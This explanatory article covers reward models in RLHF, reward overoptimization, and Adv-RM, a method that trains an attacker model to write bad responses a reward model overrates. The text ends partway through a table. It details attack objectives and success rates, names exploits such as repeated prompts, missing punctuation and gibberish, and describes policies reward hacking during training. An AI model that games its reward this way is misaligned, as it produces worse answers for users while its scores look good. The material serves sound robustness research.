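# Attacker language models that generate adversarial responses for reward model training

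## Why reward models overrate bad answers, and why one would generate such answers on purpose

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number predicting how much a person would like the response. Chatbot developers use it in place of human judges when they train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a limited number of responses at the start, and the reward model then scores as many more as the training needs.

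Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that several leading reward models mistakenly gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Even rare errors like these can do harm, because RLHF trains a policy to produce whatever scores well. If the policy happens to produce an overrated kind of response, training leads it to produce more of them. Scores then rise without the responses getting better, which researchers call reward hacking.

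One remedy is to find the errors first by having a second language model, the attacker, generate bad responses that the reward model overrates. Developers then retrain the reward model on these responses or use them to catch its errors while the policy is still training. Both the reason for doing this and the main difficulty with it come from how a reward model learns its scores.

### From comparisons to scores

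Reward models learn from human comparisons of responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels are noisy, since labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

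To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It says that the probability of a person preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The training loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

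Suppose the chosen response scores 1.0 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen response is 69%. The loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, which widens the gap; at a gap of 3, the loss would be about 0.05. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the gap and the loss unchanged. A single score therefore means little until someone sets a zero point, for instance by shifting all scores so that ordinary responses average zero.

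RLHF then uses the finished reward model to train the policy. The starting point is the SFT model, a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses ("SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning). The policy $\pi$ begins as a copy of it and changes so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the SFT model to give a response, that response contributes $\ln 20$, about 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, it has to score 0.3 points higher to offset the penalty.

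Best-of-n sampling can exploit a reward model without training the policy. The SFT model writes n responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This also moves the output away from the SFT model, by a KL of roughly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for n = 1,000.

### Where the scores go wrong

A reward model learns from a small sample of the responses a language model could write, mostly ones written by an SFT model. Many features correlate with quality in that sample. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may infer that longer is better without limit, and nothing in the data contradicts it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a milder form of this problem. Labellers made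 small edits to improve summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

During RLHF, the policy's responses then drift away from the sample the reward model was trained on. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at successive points of training and compared their reward scores. The gaps shrank until most pairs scored nearly the same, and they interpreted this as the reward model losing its ability to tell responses apart. The gaps may also have shrunk partly because the policy's responses became more similar to each other.

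Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, identical except for their random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. The largest ones judged summaries with a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time, and their rankings diverged further during RLHF. The preference data determined how the models scored familiar responses, but their scores for unfamiliar ones depended on the random seed.

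### A test bed in which true quality is known

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, letting some move further from the SFT model than others, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

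Repeating that for many reward models would take an enormous number of human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a large, 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and measured the gold score throughout.

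The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This is reward overoptimization. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight above. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimized further before the gain started to shrink. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

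Random error alone would not explain why the true score eventually falls. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the true score. If the noise varied as much as the true score, each extra proxy point would bring half a point of true score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data. That diagnosis is the best argument for an attacker, because enough ordinary data averages out noise but leaves these systematic errors in place until someone adds the missing kinds of responses to the training data.

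A weakness of the test bed is that its ground truth is another neural network. Gao and colleagues point out that it misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that the gold and proxy models may share errors that a human would notice.

Researchers still use the design, now at larger scale. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score achievable with each proxy grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons (for the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about as well). This growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

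Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that no method of using the comparisons can beat this rate. The proof assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about which responses are good. An attacker breaks that assumption because it selects responses using the scores of a reward model already trained on earlier labels. So the theorem does not rule out that a modest number of well-chosen pairs could achieve what a great many ordinary ones cannot. They leave the adaptive choice of pairs to future work.

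### What KL penalties and ensembles achieved

The KL penalty was the earliest defence. Stiennon and colleagues included it partly to stop the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model had seen. Gao and colleagues found that changing the penalty's weight altered how far the policy moved from its starting point, but not its gold score at a given distance, so the effect resembled stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on their settings. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that it restrains the policy even when a large change would be an improvement.

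An ensemble addresses the errors more directly. Developers train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that when one overrates a response, the others will not. If five reward models give a response 2.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, the mean is 0.5, which is still inflated by the one that overrated it. A cautious rule uses the lowest score, 0.0. Another subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which gives about 0.2 if the multiple is 0.5. The spread among the scores, called ensemble disagreement, serves as a warning sign that the response may be overrated.

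Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a version of the Gao test bed. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a KL penalty with weight 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse.

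Eisenstein and colleagues, working with human preference data, got less encouraging results. Ensembles did help, especially when their members were pretrained separately. On summaries, the best-of-n response chosen by such an ensemble beat the SFT model's output 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the average single reward model. But ensembles did not prevent some reward hacks. About 8% of the responses in the data for a helpful assistant were lists; after RLHF against an ensemble, about half were. Summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble had learned the same bias, so their scores did not disagree enough to reveal the problem.

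Later work supports both findings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy keeps its gains under the gold reward when the proxy's scores are close to the gold scores, and uses this to show why averaging over several training runs helps. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that ensembles are limited because disagreement can reveal errors peculiar to one judge but not an error that all judges share. Even quite different judges may share an error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers on solutions to school mathematics problems. With long enough training, the average verdict kept improving while the share of correct answers fell.

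### The idea of an attacker

The proposal to search for such errors predates RLHF for chatbots. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed that a learning system is in effect an adversary of its reward function, and that the system has the advantage because it searches for loopholes while the reward function is static. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that could search for situations that the system rates highly and a human rates poorly. They added that this agent should be in some sense more powerful than the agent it checks, but they did not build it. They also suggested combining several reward functions, and warned that some bad behaviour might still score well on all of them.

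They compared their proposal to generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had introduced for producing images and other data. Two networks train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample $x$ came from the real data. Training alternates between them on the objective

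$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]$$

so the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes and the generator gets better at making them. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the pair to police and counterfeiters. The discriminator never runs short of labelled examples, because whoever runs the training knows which samples came out of the generator.

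Nothing so convenient exists for reward models. A response isn't necessarily bad because an attacker wrote it, since a language model told to find high-scoring answers may well find good ones. The high score is easy to confirm by running the reward model and comparing the result with the scores of ordinary responses. Low quality is harder to confirm, because the reward model was supposed to judge quality and the search looks for responses it misjudges. People could judge instead, as the 2016 proposal assumed, but Bukharin and colleagues consider that expensive and difficult. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker and labels its responses without human help. Adv-RM and related methods all need some substitute for human judgment, and they differ considerably in what they use.

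Labelling a good answer as adversarial can make the reward model worse. Suppose an attacker writes a terse but correct answer that the reward model scores at 1.0, while an ordinary response to the same prompt scores 0.2. A scheme that mistakes the terse answer for an adversarial one will label it as the rejected response in the pair. The loss on that pair is $-\ln 0.31$, about 1.17, whereas the correct label would have given 0.37. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap, which for this loss equals one minus the probability assigned to the labelled winner, is 0.69 instead of 0.31. Pairs built this way always contradict the reward model's current scores, so each one changes the model more than a pair it already ranks correctly, even when the label is wrong. The reward model then learns to give terse correct answers lower scores, and a policy trained on those scores learns to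 stop producing them.

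## Adv-RM: training a model to find responses that two reward models disagree about

Adv-RM uses a second reward model where the 2016 proposal would have used a person. If the target reward model gives a response a high score and the second gives it a very low one, at least one of them is wrong. Adv-RM assumes the target is wrong, and trains an attacker to produce as many such responses as possible.

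Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology wanted training data for better reward models and a way to measure how robust a reward model is. The only reliable test they knew of was to run RLHF and see how long the policy took to start reward hacking. That is expensive if people do the checking, and small failures are easy to miss. Researchers test the robustness of image classifiers more directly, by attacking them and counting how often the attacks work. Attacks are harder to construct for text, because words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. A reward model also ranks pairs of responses, so a successful attack has to produce a pair that it ranks in the wrong order.

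### What the attacker maximises

Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, because the training loss depends only on gaps between scores. Bukharin and colleagues therefore first normalise each model's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a score of 2 means two standard deviations above that model's average. $R_1$ is the target model's normalised score, and $R_2$ is the second model's.

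An obvious objective for the attacker is ensemble disagreement, the standard deviation of the two scores, which is proportional to $|R_1 - R_2|$. The target should also score the response higher than an ordinary answer, so the response must satisfy $R_1(x,y) > T(x)$, where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the SFT model's responses to the same prompt.

This objective has a flaw, which Bukharin and colleagues point out themselves. Both reward models may rate a response highly and disagree only about how good it is. They therefore replaced plain disagreement with a weighted difference:

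$$\max_{\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the attacker, and $\lambda$ is a constant that is normally greater than 1. They tried values of 8, 10 and 12.

Two responses to a prompt whose threshold is 0 show why $\lambda$ has to exceed 1. Response A scores 3.5 from the target and 0.5 from the second model. Response B scores 0.6 and −2.0. With $\lambda = 1$, A ranks first, with 3.0 to B's 2.6. But both models score A above average, so A is probably a good answer that the target overrates. B is the better attack candidate, since the target rates it above average and the second model rates it among the worst. With $\lambda = 10$, B ranks first, with 20.6 to A's −1.5. Any $\lambda$ above 1.16 would put B ahead here, though a value that low would still rank A above many weaker attacks.

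A large $\lambda$ creates a different problem, which the threshold solves. Response C scores −3 from both models. With $\lambda = 10$ its objective is −3 + 30 = 27, which is higher than B's, even though the target model also gives C a low score. Lowering the second model's score by one point raises the objective ten times as much as raising the target's score by one point, so an attacker without a threshold could reach a high objective by writing text that is bad in every way.

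### Turning the objective into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response the attacker writes. Adv-RM uses one formula for responses that clear the threshold and another for those that do not:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - 25 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line corrects an extra minus sign in the printed version. In the revision of 11 April 2025, Bukharin and colleagues subtract a constant $C$ there, and their appendix sets $C = -25$, which would add 25 points to the reward for every failed attack. But they also write that the constant is meant to make the second case always worth less than the first, so the reward in the second case has to be $R_1 - 25$.

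Even with the sign corrected, "always" is slightly too strong. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that just clears the threshold but scores above 2.5 from the second model can earn less than one that just misses it. This does no harm, because a response the second model rates that highly is probably good, and so not the kind the attacker is meant to find. Keeping $R_1$ in the second line helps at the start of training. Failed attempts earn slightly more the nearer they are to the threshold, so the attacker can learn to move toward it before it has fooled the target.

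The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The training algorithm is RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Responses above that average become more likely and responses below it become less likely. Bukharin and colleagues sampled four per prompt. The numbers in this table are invented, with a threshold of 0 and $\lambda = 10$:

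| Target's score | Second model's score | Reward | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.5 | 16.0 | −18.4 | +34.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −4.4 | −11.6 | +7.2 |
| −0.2 | −1.0 | −25.2 | −4.6 | −20.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | −25.5 | −4.5 | −21.0 |

Training reinforces the first response by far the most. It also reinforces the second a little, even though the second reward model scores it slightly above average, because it clears the threshold and other responses still don't. Once most of the attacker's responses clear the threshold, the second model's score will account for most of the differences in reward, and responses like this one will earn relatively low rewards. With the sign as printed, the two failures would have earned 24.8 and 24.5, more than either success, and the attacker would have learned to write responses that the target scores below average.

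As intended, the target model's score rose during training while the second model's score fell. The responses also scored badly on the gold reward. Training one attacker took about 12 hours on 16 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, roughly as long as an ordinary RLHF run in the same experiments.

### The filter

Adv-RM saves every response the attacker produces during training, including many early failures, and then keeps only those that pass two tests. The target's score must exceed $T(x)$, and the weighted difference $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ must have a z-score above 1.96, meaning it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the SFT model's responses. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 2.5% of the SFT model's responses would pass the second test.

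The cutoff depends on how well the two reward models agree on ordinary responses. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8 and $\lambda = 10$, the weighted difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 100 - 16} \approx 9.2$, and the cutoff is about 18. Response B passes with 20.6, while response A is far below the cutoff at −1.5.

Both tests use the same two reward models that the attacker trained against, so the filter doesn't check quality independently. A response with scores of 1.0 and −2.0 may be a bad answer that the target overrates or a good answer that the second model underrates, and the scores are the same in both cases. The terse but correct answer discussed earlier could pass if the second model scored terse answers too low. Bukharin and colleagues argue that this should be uncommon because the responses that pass are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the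 reward models' training data. Good expert answers are well represented in that data, so a response far from it is likely to be poor. This is a reasonable guess about language models' output, but it needs testing.

### Does disagreement indicate low quality?

Bukharin and colleagues tested Adv-RM in a version of Gao and colleagues' test bed. Their gold reward was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. They used it to relabel HelpSteer2-Preference, an NVIDIA preference dataset, and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. The two models had the same starting point and data, and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data.

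For responses from the SFT model, the correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05, so disagreement gave practically no information about quality. For responses from the attacker it was −0.70, so more disagreement went with clearly worse responses. The target gave both sets similar scores, so a difference in target scores does not explain the contrast.

They conclude that disagreement is informative when it is high and nearly useless when it is low. This would explain why an ensemble that penalizes disagreement throughout RLHF may mostly add noise, while an attacker that seeks out extreme disagreement can still find real errors. Part of the contrast may be statistical, though, because a correlation tends to be larger when the data cover a wider range, and the attacker was meant to widen the range of disagreement.

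It is also not entirely clear which quantity they measured, since the paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the weighted difference. Plain disagreement fits the first figure better. With $\lambda = 10$, the weighted difference is almost entirely the second model's score with its sign reversed, so a correlation of −0.05 would mean that the second model's scores were almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary responses.

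A newer and larger test found a weaker but similar relationship. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate portions of a public dataset. A preference model compares two responses and outputs the probability that the first is better. They treated a language model's labels as correct. On 37,614 new comparisons, the average of the five models was wrong 24.3% of the time. It was wrong 40.6% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most, and 8% on the tenth where they disagreed least.

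So errors are more common when disagreement is high, but most high-disagreement predictions were still correct. A randomly chosen error has higher disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These comparisons came from an existing dataset rather than from an attacker, so the result is more comparable to the −0.05 than to the −0.70.

Formenti and colleagues also trained language models to seek out disagreement, but with a different setup from Adv-RM. One model, the Leader, writes a response meant to cause little disagreement within the ensemble. Another, the Follower, reads that response and writes an alternative meant to cause as much disagreement as possible. Neither response has to score highly. Training nearly tripled the average disagreement, measured as variance, from 0.0051 to 0.0139.

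At a cutoff that flagged the top 10% of the untrained models' comparisons, the share of all comparisons that were both flagged and wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6% after training. But only 29.7% of the trained models' flagged comparisons were wrong, and their overall error rate fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. Searching for disagreement alone therefore made errors easier to find with a disagreement filter, but not more common. This roughly matches the example of responses A and B, where plain disagreement picks out the response that is probably good. Adv-RM's threshold and large $\lambda$ select for disagreement in one particular direction, and the first question is whether this makes the attacks more reliable.

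### Success rates when the gold reward is known

Bukharin and colleagues use two criteria for a successful attack. Under the standard criterion, the target must score one response above another while the gold reward ranks them in the opposite order. This can happen by chance when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. Under the strict criterion, the attacking response must score above the SFT model's average on the target and at least 1.96 standard deviations below the SFT model's average on the gold reward. They describe this gold-reward cutoff as the bottom 5% of ordinary responses, but for a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%.

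Adv-RM wrote four attacks per prompt and submitted the one with the largest weighted difference. On prompts used in training, it succeeded 99.31% of the time by the standard criterion and 92.91% by the strict one. On the 128 test prompts, it succeeded every time by both criteria, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 98%. The two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, yet the attacker found responses that one scored above average and the other scored very low.

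The other attacks did far worse:

| Attack | Standard, training prompts | Strict, training prompts | Standard, test prompts | Strict, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization | 8.31% | 2.85% | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| Answers from other prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TextFooler | 9.57% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99.31% | 92.91% | 100% | 100% |

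TextFooler swaps words for synonyms. Bukharin and colleagues gave it at least 50 attempts per prompt and kept those that raised the target's score the most. The style attack, StyleAdv, used a larger language model to rewrite responses as Shakespearean English, biblical prose, journalism, satire or stream of consciousness. Researchers designed both methods to change a text classifier's output without changing the text's meaning. Getting a reward model to overrate a bad answer requires almost the opposite, because the response has to become much worse while its score stays high. Synonyms hardly change the quality of an answer. TextFooler can therefore reverse the order of two nearly equal responses, which explains its 18.8%, but it never produced a response with a very low gold reward.

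Over-optimization failed for another reason. This attack is ordinary RLHF run for too long, in this case for 150 steps when the policy was at its best after 50. The policy learns to get high scores from the target, but its training doesn't require the responses to be bad. Bukharin and colleagues found that it often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Many of its responses, like response A, had very high scores that were at least partly deserved.

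An ablation that removed one part of Adv-RM at a time supports this explanation. For the full method, this comparison uses the strict rate on training prompts.

| Version of Adv-RM | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.91% |
| Without filtering | 73.27% |
| With equal weights ($\lambda = 1$) | 16.41% |
| Without the threshold | 0% |

Removing the filter lowers the attacker's success rate, but it still succeeds most of the time. The weighting matters much more. With equal weights, the attacker can gain as much reward by raising the target model's score as by lowering the second model's, and its success rate falls most of the way to the rate for over-optimization. Without the threshold, the attacker can get a high reward for responses that both models score low, like response C, and none of its attacks succeed.

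Scrambling the attacker's output can also keep it from writing good answers, without a second reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker only on the target reward model's score, and scrambles the attacker's output so that the reward model receives meaningless text. In one version, a fixed random permutation replaces every token (a word or piece of a word) with another from the vocabulary. The attacker writes a fluent sentence, the reward model scores the scrambled version, and reinforcement learning trains the attacker to write sentences that score highly once scrambled.

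The target reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. It gave the trained attacker's gibberish an average score of 43.78, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. All 800 gibberish responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Before training, only about 1% of the scrambled responses did, and random token sequences never did. The reward model therefore normally gives gibberish low scores, but it scores particular kinds extremely highly, and a search guided by the score can find them.

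Over-optimization on fluent text thus seems to fail as an attack because the search begins with good answers and can raise the score in many ways without producing a bad one. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the search to meaningless responses, maximising the target's score was enough. Adv-RM's attacker writes ordinary language, which is probably closer to what a policy would produce during RLHF. A policy that starts from a competent chat model is unlikely to produce a long string of unrelated words and code fragments, let alone one that fools the reward model. Length also mattered in another version of the gibberish attack. Responses cut off at 1,792 tokens or earlier scored below the GPT-5 average, and the score then jumped from about 7 to above 30 when the reward model was given all 2,048 tokens.

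### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that were near the top of the original RewardBench: Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which had been the gold reward in the previous experiment. They used the 70B model as the second reward model when attacking the other two, and an unreleased NVIDIA reward model when attacking the 70B model.

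This experiment had no gold reward, so the researchers used human judges and two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B. Four people compared about 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them, and they could also say that the two responses were of similar quality. The language models compared responses to 128 prompts that the attacker had not trained on. Each language model saw every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it chose the same response both times. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each judge confirmed.

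| Target | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | TextFooler | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| | Over-optimization | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| | Over-optimization | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | TextFooler | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| | Over-optimization | 18 | 23 | 19 |
| | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |

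Adv-RM did best against every target according to every judge. The human judgments are the most direct evidence, since they don't rely on a model to stand in for a person, but they come from small samples. The 79% success rate against the 340B model has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so it doesn't establish that this model was harder to fool than the 70B model, at 83%. The 100% against Skywork is compatible with a true rate of about 94%. The paper's introduction reports success rates above 80% for all three targets, slightly more than the 79% that human judges found for the largest.

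The language-model judges' results are harder to interpret. Llama 405B confirmed 24% of the attacks on the 70B model, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool the judges as well as the target, in which case the judges would understate the success rate. That may be true here, but a judge can also confirm more attacks than people do. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of TextFooler's attacks on Skywork, while people confirmed 20% and Llama 405B 2%. Judges that differ this much would also label training data differently.

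The attacks revealed a different weakness in each target. Skywork gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70B model to the long response mentioned earlier with random text in the middle, and the 340B model to responses with missing punctuation. A person would notice any of these flaws at once. They also differ from the biases that reward-model researchers usually worry about, such as a preference for length or lists, because length and lists can make an answer look better to a person too.

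The attacker that found these responses had only 8 billion parameters, even when its target had 340 billion. The 2016 proposal called for a searcher more powerful than the agent it checks, but here a much smaller one was enough. However, the attacker had help from a second large reward model, and it could submit unlimited responses and see their scores.

Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. Bukharin and colleagues report some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the attackers aimed at Skywork and at the 340B model were both rewarded for responses that the 70B model scored low, so those responses could hardly fool the 70B model too. The lack of transfer from the 70B model to the 340B model is more informative, because the attacker aimed at the 70B model trained against the unreleased reward model and had no reason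 to avoid responses that the 340B model would overrate.

This suggests that the errors Adv-RM finds are mostly specific to one reward model. Its objective selects for such errors, because a response that both models overrate gives the attacker very little reward. Attacks collected against one reward model are therefore a poor test of another. Developers have to train a new attacker against each new or retrained reward model to measure its robustness.

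## Adv-RM: retraining the reward model and running RLHF on it

An attack that fools the target reward model becomes the rejected response in a preference pair. Bukharin and colleagues take the chosen response from the SFT model, using only responses that score above $T(x)$, the target's average score for the SFT model's responses to the same prompt. The SFT model produces some bad answers, and a pair with a bad chosen response would train the reward model to score similar answers higher.

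The target's scores can be used for this choice even though the attack has just shown that they can be badly wrong. The SFT model's responses are mostly familiar text, which a reward model scores much more accurately than attacks that are unlike anything in its training data.

The target must also score the attack above the chosen response, so that each pair corrects a mistake. Suppose four SFT responses to a prompt score −0.9, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, which average zero, and an attack scores 0.6. Only the response at 0.4 can be the chosen response, because the responses at −0.9 and −0.3 are below average and the target already scores the one at 0.8 above the attack. If these were raw scores, the target would give the chosen response a 45% chance of being preferred, and the loss on the pair would be 0.80.

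Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, HelpSteer2-Preference, and train a new reward model from scratch with the same loss as before. The original data has 6,766 training pairs, so adversarial pairs make up about 13% of the mixture. The human-annotated pairs are unusually clean. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators compare most pairs, and discarded those on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no preference on average.

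Nobody checks the adversarial pairs. This probably did little harm in the synthetic experiment, where 99.31% of the attacks on training prompts were valid according to the gold reward. If the pairs used for retraining were equally reliable, about 7 in 1,000 had the wrong label. The error rate could be much higher with human preferences. People confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on the three leading reward models, and there is no such figure for the smaller reward models that Bukharin and colleagues retrained.

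They then run the attack again on the new reward model, add the examples that pass the filter to the enlarged dataset, and train another reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer works, and they stop.

### How RLHF changed

The synthetic experiment uses the same gold reward and the same kind of 8-billion-parameter reward models as the attacks. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against each reward model, using three random seeds, and tracked the gold reward. With an ordinary reward model, the policy peaked after 50 steps and then got worse. With the Adv-RM reward model, it reached a slightly higher peak and declined much less afterwards. It also showed little of the usual drift toward longer responses.

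Bukharin and colleagues say that the gain in the best policy is small and that most of the benefit comes later in training. The value of that later benefit depends on whether a developer can tell when to stop. A developer who could see the gold reward would stop the ordinary run at step 50 and lose little. Since real developers can't see it, they may stop too late, which does less harm if the reward model tolerates extra training.

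The small gain at the peak also suggests that something other than strange, overrated responses limits the best policy. A reward model trained on fewer than 7,000 comparisons probably misjudges many ordinary pairs too, and attacks of this kind do little to correct those errors.

The second experiment used the human labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, and both the reward models and the policies again started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's 70B reward model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts during training. Ordinary RLHF produced its best policy after 80 steps. With Adv-RM, the policy kept its improvement over the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, though the paper's introduction mentions only the higher figure.

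A test of 128 prompts can't narrow that range much. If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, a win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so it is hard to tell at which step a slowly declining policy drops back to the initial model's level.

The judges also differ in how independent they are. Wang and colleagues trained the 70B reward model on HelpSteer2-Preference, the same human labels used to train the 8B reward models. A bias in those labels could therefore affect both the reward model and its judge, and the judge would fail to detect the resulting reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B are more likely to detect it, although they disagreed sharply about some of the earlier attacks. No human evaluators compared the policies.

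### RRM: training on answers to other prompts

Bukharin and colleagues also compared Adv-RM with two ensembles, one of which penalized disagreement, and with RRM ("robust reward model"). In the synthetic experiment, Adv-RM did at least as well as every alternative, and with human labels it gave the most stable training. RRM was the strongest competitor, even though it doesn't use an attacker.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness in ordinary preference data. Both responses in a pair address the prompt, so a reward model can often predict the winner without using the prompt. If 80% of the chosen responses are the longer ones, a model that always picks the longer response is 80% accurate.

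To prevent this, they borrow responses from other prompts. Each prompt has two responses of its own, and they add the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts picked at random. Six responses make 15 pairs:

| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | 1 | The original human label |
| One written for this prompt, one borrowed | 8 | The one written for this prompt wins |
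| Both borrowed | 6 | Tie |

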